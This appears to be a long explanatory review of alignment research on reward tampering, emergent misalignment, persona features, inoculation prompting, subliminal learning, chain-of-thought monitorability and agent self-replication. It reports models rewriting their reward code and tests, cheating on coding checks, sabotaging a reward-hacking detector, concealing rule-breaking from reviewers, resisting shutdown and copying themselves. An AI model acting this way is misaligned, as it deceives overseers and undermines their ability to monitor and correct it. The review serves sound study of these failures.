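Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an early test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. The model could score well at first by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the final task, which they kept out of the training, the model had access to the code that calculated its own reward.

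The trained model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 per cent, and in seven of the 45 it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model that had not been trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot explain the difference. When Denison's team retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

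So a minor fault did lead to a more serious one that nobody had rewarded, but only very rarely, and in a series arranged to build towards it, much as Avida's rewards built towards EQU. A low rate still matters more during reinforcement learning than in a finished product, because if one attempt in 700 rewrites the reward undetected, further training could make tampering common.

### Insecure code and harmless tricks

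Denison's tasks all involved cheating of some kind. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a fault spreading much more widely, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a fairly small set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should enslave people.

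The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the fault had spread.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley's team also trained models. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The teaching examples contained the same insecure code, so the code alone could not have caused the hostile answers. The original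 and teaching datasets differed in what the code implied about an assistant that would write it.

Insecure code can hurt whoever runs it, so it is already a fairly serious fault. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested milder faults. They wrote about a thousand short exchanges in which the assistant games a stated scoring rule, for instance by stuffing an essay with keywords a grader counts. In a control set, the assistant answered the same requests properly. After training on the tricks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gamed new tasks and tended to choose careless graders when given a choice. It sometimes wrote fantasies about ruling the world or tried to avoid being shut down. Two smaller Qwen models showed little or no misalignment beyond gaming.

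All these models imitated written examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, because its grader overlooked changes to the tests. By the end of training it tried to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks, while a copy with a stricter grader almost never did. The fault did not spread to general malice, and the cheating version scored 0 per cent on the main test for malicious or illegal advice. But it did spread to other kinds of dishonest work. The model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of its objective.

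### Cheating in Anthropic's own training tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which comes closer than the earlier studies to the way a company trains its models. They took a pretrained model and taught it three ways to cheat on coding tests, either through its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. The first ends the program with a signal that normally means success before any test can fail. The second returns an object that compares as equal to anything. The third adds a file that makes the testing software report failures as passes. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones where the tricks worked.

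The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. They tested it at intervals for six other kinds of misconduct, which rose sharply when it learned to cheat. When they asked the trained model about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding harmful aims. In another test, it had to help build a detector for reward hacking, working as a coding agent on the research project's own files. It tried to sabotage the detector in 12 per cent of runs, although no task in its training had rewarded sabotage.

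The sabotage is more worrying than Betley's results because the agent acted against human control by damaging a detector, whereas Betley's models only wrote in a chat that AI should rule. To count as hostile in the sense used here, the agent would have to keep doing this when circumstances changed, and a rate of one run in eight does not show whether it would.

Anthropic's usual safety training only partly corrected the model's misbehavior. After further reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, the model behaved well in tests that looked like chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Closing the loopholes so that the model never learned to cheat prevented the wider misbehavior, as did safety training on a greater variety of situations.

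One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a line to the training instructions saying, for example, that using the shortcut is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was 75 to 90 per cent lower, a figure that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites. Anthropic has since used the method in training its released models.

This result complicates Ngo and Cotra's argument about goals, which is based on what training rewards. The inoculated and ordinary models earned the same rewards for much the same cheating, but only the ordinary model became broadly misaligned. Developers may therefore be able to limit the damage from a badly designed reward by telling the model that cheating is allowed. The same approach would not have worked in Avida, because telling an organism that fast reproduction was allowed would not have changed which organisms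 multiplied.

Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's model or its training tasks, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main findings with Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has published. They took 103 coding problems, made the test cases wrong so that honest solutions would fail, and used instructions that described some ways to cheat. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from simulated conversations that another model conducted and graded. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the tenth, it worked for a trading firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager was found to have broken the rules, and it could invent the violation.

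Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with an inoculation prompt did cheat, but their misconduct ended at about the same level as in runs without cheating. Jose and Stastny repeated each of these conditions five times, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

### What sort of character would do this

The usual explanation for these results is that a model infers from its training what character it is supposed to be. In pretraining it predicts writing by and about all kinds of people, including liars, criminals and fictional villains, so it learns which traits tend to go together. Later training makes the helpful assistant its default character. If new examples show the assistant slipping insecure code to a trusting user, strengthening the traits of a malicious character makes those examples easier to predict, and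 that character's other traits get stronger too. Writing insecure code for a security class, or cheating with permission, does not imply a malicious character, so training on such examples should do less harm.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components called features, which often respond to a recognisable theme. They found the thousand features whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice, and tested them by "steering", which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it.

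One feature had a particularly strong effect. The researchers called it the toxic persona because, in ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed them. This is better evidence than a correlation, because altering a feature that merely accompanied the change in behaviour would not have these effects.

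When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice in several fields, the model became broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each attempt, which is much too little information to describe a whole character, so the model had probably learned the character in earlier training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona.

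*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Steering previously well-behaved models with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of their answers misaligned, and the features responded to web pages about villains and domination. Different faults also seem to push a model in a similar direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a model, one narrowly trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. They gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 27, 35 and 27 per cent of cases respectively. All three also came to favour much the same misaligned responses over aligned ones, but the medical version had written those responses, which may exaggerate the resemblance.

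Several of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, satire or deliberately terrible advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. Some hostile answers may therefore be closer to a comic impression of a villain than to the planning that Omohundro described. A model doing such an impression could still do damage if it had access to a company's servers, but there is less reason to expect it to wait for a good opportunity.

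Jose and Stastny ran a harder test of the explanation that misalignment spreads because a model associates cheating with bad characters. If this is right, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is respectable should prevent the spread. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

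The documents could create a new association. With a different set, which claimed that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model more likely to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can add an association but are too few to override one that pretraining has already established. They tested only one model, and a larger or better-written collection might work. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating did not predict how learning to cheat would change it, which is a problem for developers who rely on asking models for their opinions.

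### Models in which the fault stayed narrow

An earlier replication, from which Jose and Stastny adapted two of their tests, had given more mixed results. It covered four open-weight models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. After training on documents about the tricks, the smallest Olmo model framed its human colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another that differed only in its random starting conditions. On every other test it misbehaved in at most 10 per cent of cases. Inoculation had no clear benefit.

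Another team found that cheating led to almost no wider misbehaviour. It trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, on many kinds of coding task with many different loopholes, which the models had to discover for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. On one set of tasks, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models went on to cheat more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests hardly changed and stayed close to zero. If the character explanation is right, telling the models during training that cheating was evil should have made matters worse, but it did not.

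Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples. The researchers' best guess is that, because the loopholes were varied, the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. The invented documents in Anthropic's study may also have helped misalignment spread by presenting separate tricks as examples of a single kind of behaviour. But Jose and Stastny found that it spread without such documents, so the documents cannot be essential. Finding the cause would require varying the model, the loopholes and the source of knowledge one at a time, which nobody has yet done.

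Models differ in how far learned cheating spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models that learned one group of exploits and then encountered new ones. GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only on request. A fault that stays narrow can still be serious, since a model that replaces system software to pass a test is misaligned even if it remains polite about everything else.

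Results from training on insecure code are uneven too. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and on insecure code, each with two random starting points. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned both times. Three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible overall, and models that started out better behaved deteriorated more.

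Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger for misalignment, so their results do not show that small models are safe. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from bad advice, and other researchers have used it to misalign models with 14 billion weights, a sixteenth of the size of Qwen3-235B. Newer models may be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that the two most recent changed least. Of those two, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, while Gemma 4 became more deceptive even though its average score barely moved. Among the older models, newer ones were not consistently more resistant, so the difference may owe more to how particular developers train their models than to general progress.

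### Smooth and sudden changes

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's conduct deteriorates gradually within a single run. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased steadily as the model got better at predicting its bad training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a later and sharper change. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by the eighth of 40 training steps without detectable misalignment, but its conduct deteriorated soon afterwards.

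They recommend stopping training early, which would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. That is an easy precaution for a company that fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of examples. It offers less protection against reward hacking, because in Jose and Stastny's runs the wider misconduct rose together with the cheating, with no safe interval between them.

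Some of the suddenness may come from tests that count only complete failures. As with the five releases of the invented agent earlier, such tests can make a smooth underlying change look like a jump. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model's answers still looked entirely harmless. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code they appeared only when three-quarters of the examples were bad. Monitoring features might give earlier warning, provided that researchers already know which ones to watch.

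### Repairs and what remains after them

A small amount of further training can apparently restore a model that a small amount has corrupted. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. These results suggest that the change is shallow and that a developer who noticed it could reverse it in minutes.

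Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such results are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. With their original data, the model recovered after about 40 safe examples and then resisted a second attempt to corrupt it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could corrupt the repaired model again. They conclude that both the damage and the repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data. The experiment covers one fairly small model, but it is a reason to distrust any claim that a certain number of safe examples will repair a corrupted model.

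Dubiński and colleagues found a further difficulty, which is that a repaired model may still misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual test questions in two ways. One was plain. The other told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, as in the coding examples:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
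|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who asked only the plain questions would conclude that the helpful conversations had solved the problem. The trigger can also be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

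The original study's teaching control, which gave a good reason for the insecure code, reduced the spread of misalignment but prevented it less fully than it first seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question included a similar remark about preparing a class, though the remark had little effect on GPT-4o.

Inoculation has the same weakness. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains the method as narrowing the gap between what the instructions lead a model to do and what the examples show, so that training has less to change. The instructions may then become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction describing this behaviour. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if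 another model had written the false answers used in training, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar or opposite instructions had no effect, so the remaining danger was mostly confined to the exact wording used in training. This case is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

Training the model on helpful examples afterwards left less misalignment. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions in the Python format, about ten times its rate on plain questions. Most of the misalignment was gone, but this rate still means about 4,000 misaligned answers per million such requests.

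Ofria's organisms in Avida also behaved well in tests and differently elsewhere, but only because his screening deleted those that failed the tests. Nobody screened these models that way. Training them on a mix of good and bad examples was enough to produce the same pattern, and real training data are always mixed. Developers can look for the hidden bad behavior by writing test questions that resemble the bad examples, as Dubiński and colleagues did, but they need to know which examples were bad.

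## How today's design choices carry over into later systems

Each fault described so far developed inside one model. These faults would affect later models only if developers reused something, such as training text, an older model's answers, a network design or an agent's saved notes. Developers usually choose these things for their cost and performance in the next product, but a choice that gets harder to undo with time could also shape systems that nobody has planned yet. Economists have studied this effect in other technologies.

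### How a small lead becomes permanent

Path dependence is the degree to which an end result depends on the order and details of earlier steps. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) built a simple model of it in which people choose between technologies one after another, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that railway gauges work like this because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

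Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Every earlier sale of a technology adds half a point to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each buys their favourite. Once A is five sales ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference for B, so everyone buys A from then on. On average, one of the technologies gets five sales ahead after 25 sales, and the order in which buyers arrive decides which one.

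Undoing this is cheap at the start. When A is five ahead, a payment of just over half a point would persuade the next buyer who prefers B to choose B. After another hundred sales, the payment would have to be more than 50 points.

The two technologies in this example are equally good, but *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that a market can also lock in an inferior one. Early buyers compare the technologies as they are, and have no reason to pay for the neglected one's potential. Buyers who expect A to win have even more reason to choose it.

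AI developers share software, data and methods, so they could become locked into early design choices. But a company training a new model can drop an old choice more easily than a railway can replace its track.

### Whether the order of training matters

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisers, has applied the same idea to training, distinguishing training that ends in the same place whatever route it takes from training whose result depends on the route. In the earlier example of a one-weight network with a loss of (w − 3)², every starting point leads to 3. A loss of (w² − 1)² has two lowest points, at 1 and −1. With small steps, gradient descent goes to 1 if it starts at 0.1 and to −1 if it starts at −0.1. Both results give zero loss in training, but two networks that reached different lowest points might act differently in new situations, like the maze system that looked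 for exits and the one that looked for green things.

According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, if path dependence is high, intervening early in training can have a large effect on how a model turns out. If it is low, early intervention achieves little, but small differences in training procedure are also less likely to make one laboratory's models much worse aligned than another's. Reinforcement learning probably increases path dependence, because it trains on the model's own attempts and so cannot reinforce a strategy the model never tries.

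Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether a model's training history can matter even when its behaviour does not reveal that history. They made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion weights and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, for instance, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All six then had the same training in following instructions, after which they scored within about one percentage point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

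The researchers then trained the copies on the same pairs of better and worse answers, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy previously trained on web pages, but by only 24.0 points in the one trained on the safety text. The usual tests had therefore missed a difference that affected how the models responded to later training.

However, the safety text protected the model only if it came last, and the protection was lost when filtered web text followed it. The effect also nearly disappeared when the final text was only a few hundredths of one per cent of the earlier training. This is path dependence, but unlike in Arthur's lock-in, the influence of an earlier step faded instead of growing.

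### What models read about AI

Developers pretrain models largely on web text, which includes much fiction and argument about machines that turn against people. Some researchers worry that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems described in its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text that differed only in its content about AI.

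The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

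The team then presented each model with thousands of situations and two possible actions. The misaligned action would help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
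|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent are weak evidence of any tendency. Adding bad examples made no difference in situations that the documents did not cover. The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered model, which did better on both sets of questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to new situations.

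The researchers then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. This did not remove the difference between the model whose pretraining included good examples and the one pretrained on ordinary text. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the second 34 per cent. The model pretrained with bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But bad examples caused lasting harm when the team added them late in pretraining.

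Good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. With these late additions, models trained as assistants made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples had been present throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many documents, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again.

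These were small models answering two-choice questions, with a single training run for each kind of text and no reinforcement learning. The good examples did not protect them against emergent misalignment, and scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points on average.

The experiments still suggest how one generation of AI could influence the next. When a model misbehaves, people write about it, and later models are trained on what those people wrote. Developers can interrupt this process by filtering out that text or by adding a fairly small number of better examples to outweigh it.

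### Models trained on other models' output

Developers also train models on text that other models have written, since it is cheap and plentiful. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. Students can copy their teacher's visible faults, but developers can filter those out of the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass from teacher to student despite such filtering.

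Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could acquire misaligned behaviour in the same way from data that look entirely safe.

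Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that learning to love cats changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, its output then changes by about g · d, where g is the list of slopes that relate the output to each weight. A student that still has the original weights takes a small step towards matching that output, which changes its own weights by η(g · d)g. To see how far this takes the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply the step by d:

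η(g · d)² ≥ 0

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change. It usually moves the student in the same direction, even if the subject has nothing to do with cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its slopes are different. In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models that had started separately. But developers often start students from weights derived from the teacher, and the guarantee applies in those cases.

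Later work suggests that a shared starting point helps preferences pass from a teacher model to a student but is not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent of students did so, still far more than chance would produce, with a median gain of only 0.8 points.

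Traits passed between different models more reliably with another method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) notes that a teacher's full set of probabilities can carry more information about hidden traits than finished text can. Developers increasingly use this kind of training.

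Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a common method called LoRA that uses less computing power, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when given none. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. The two teams used different models and settings, so both findings could be correct.

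The earlier example of inconspicuous copies assumed that a hidden trait would pass from one generation to the next. This might happen through subliminal learning, but most experiments on it test preferences for particular animals. A closer test would be to train students on the harmless output of a teacher that behaves badly only when it is unobserved, then check whether the students do the same.

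### Reasoning that people can read

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that developers introduced this to make models more capable. A network has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, which limits how much processing it can do in one pass. If it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can continue the work in another pass. As a by-product, people can read the steps or have other models search them for signs of misconduct.

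*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, warned that this advantage might not last and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Whether training rewards the reasoning text itself matters a great deal, because a model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to stop writing this without learning to stop cheating. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally given graders reasoning text during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor.

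OpenAI's findings have become less reassuring over time. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the company reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully worse. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' difficulty in controlling what they wrote as reassuring. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and better at controlling its written reasoning. Most of the concerning results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. The company says that preserving readable reasoning is a core research goal, and that it also needs other ways of checking models.

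In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) link the problem to several ordinary choices. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

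Astra's design drew particular attention because part of its network is looped. In an ordinary network, data pass through each layer once before the model writes something. A looped network sends them through the same block of layers several times without writing text in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped networks have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

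Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help create an industry standard. Savings of 50 to 90 per cent in computing power would mean an ordinary network needs two to ten times as much for the same performance. If one company went back to ordinary networks while its rivals did not, only that company would need the extra computing power. The actual increase from replacing Astra's design is unknown, since only part of its network is looped.

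### Agents with memory, tools and long tasks

Developers now give agents tools, tasks that last for hours or days, and files for saving what they work out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that work on a research problem for up to 48 hours. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, and the agent reads a file of its earlier attempts and their scores.

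If a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's saved notes, the new model could read about a shortcut the old one discovered and pick up the habit. How much harm the shortcut can do depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only chat can't use advice on getting round a test, but an agent that can run commands may act on it. Longer tasks could also affect how systems behave, since Ngo expected such tasks to favour systems that pursue outcomes.

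Arthur's model fits agents with memory quite well. An agent with two years of notes on a company's customers may be worth more to the company than a better agent with no notes, and each month of use adds to its lead. Replacing the agent would then be expensive, even if it had begun to misbehave.

Researchers have measured little of this. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their agents and found cheating in 2.4 per cent, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others concealed a step that broke the rules so that an automated reviewer would approve the method. The study had no comparison group of agents without memory, so it cannot show whether saved notes made cheating more likely. One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read, correct or delete them.

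### How developers can undo earlier choices

Companies often train new models from scratch. A fault that existed only in the old weights then disappears, although it may return if the developers reuse the text or graders that caused it. OpenAI says it improved both the mixture of pretraining text and the grading during reinforcement learning for Astra. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

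Developers can also train an existing model further, but how well this works depends on when the model learned the habit they want to change. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases habits from earlier fine-tuning, while habits from pretraining are much more robust. Good behaviour learned in fine-tuning is therefore easy to lose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which as few as ten hostile examples were enough to get past a model's safety training. It also cites a study in which researchers trained a model to misbehave only after a particular trigger, and the misbehaviour survived several kinds of later safety training.

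The most encouraging evidence is what Chen's agents achieved. The researchers gave them ten known faults to reduce, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, training it for about 30 minutes on one processor in each attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

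The agents reduced all ten faults. For every fault, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, an automated researcher trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's scores on the ten faults came close to those of the released model.

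The study covers faults that researchers already knew how to measure. When the agents worked with only one test for a fault, the improvement did not generalise, so these results depend on having several good tests. Even several good tests could miss a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, like the ones that Dubiński and colleagues found. Relying on AI systems for the repairs is also risky, since a small share of these agents cheated and developers already use such systems to build new models.

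### What would show that a choice had become irreversible

A difference that survives some later training may not be permanent. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same assistant training, and most of its safety examples concerned misuse by people rather than misconduct by AI. The 25-point gap between their models might have closed with more examples or more relevant ones.

A better test would start with pairs of models that differ in a single early choice and give both models increasing amounts of corrective training. If the gap between them kept shrinking, developers could undo the choice with enough corrective training. If the gap stopped shrinking, or came back after further harmless training, the early choice would have had an effect that this kind of correction could not remove. A fault that returned in a model trained from scratch, after the developers thought they had removed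 its source, would be more serious still.

The important figure for network designs and agents' memories is how much a company would lose by changing back when its competitors did not. In the example of the two technologies, that loss rose from half a percentage point of sales to 50 points. OpenAI calls one such cost the "monitorability tax". It is the extra computing power needed to get the same results from a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. If this cost rose with each release and customers refused to pay it, companies could be unable to afford readable reasoning even though they still knew how to build models with it.

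## Tests of copying, inheritance and rivalry among AI agents

An agent's saved notes can outlast the model that wrote them, but so far people have usually decided where agents and their notes go next. The ecosystem scenario, in which selection happens in an open environment, would require agents that copy themselves, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies. Since 2024 several groups have tested whether agents can copy themselves, but there is much less evidence about inheritance and rivalry.

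### Copies on a computer that researchers provide

During 2024, OpenAI and Google reported that their models could not replicate themselves. In December, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai disputed that this was true of AI in general. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they built agents on two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An agent that instead relied on a company's server would stop, along with all its copies, when the company switched the server off.

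The researchers told each agent to set up a running copy of itself on the same machine, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if the copy worked and did not depend on the original. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama agent in five. Neither ever refused. In three trials the Llama agent failed to identify what a copy needs. In another failed trial, an agent responded to a possible conflict between two programs by shutting down the server that ran its own language model, which stopped the agent.

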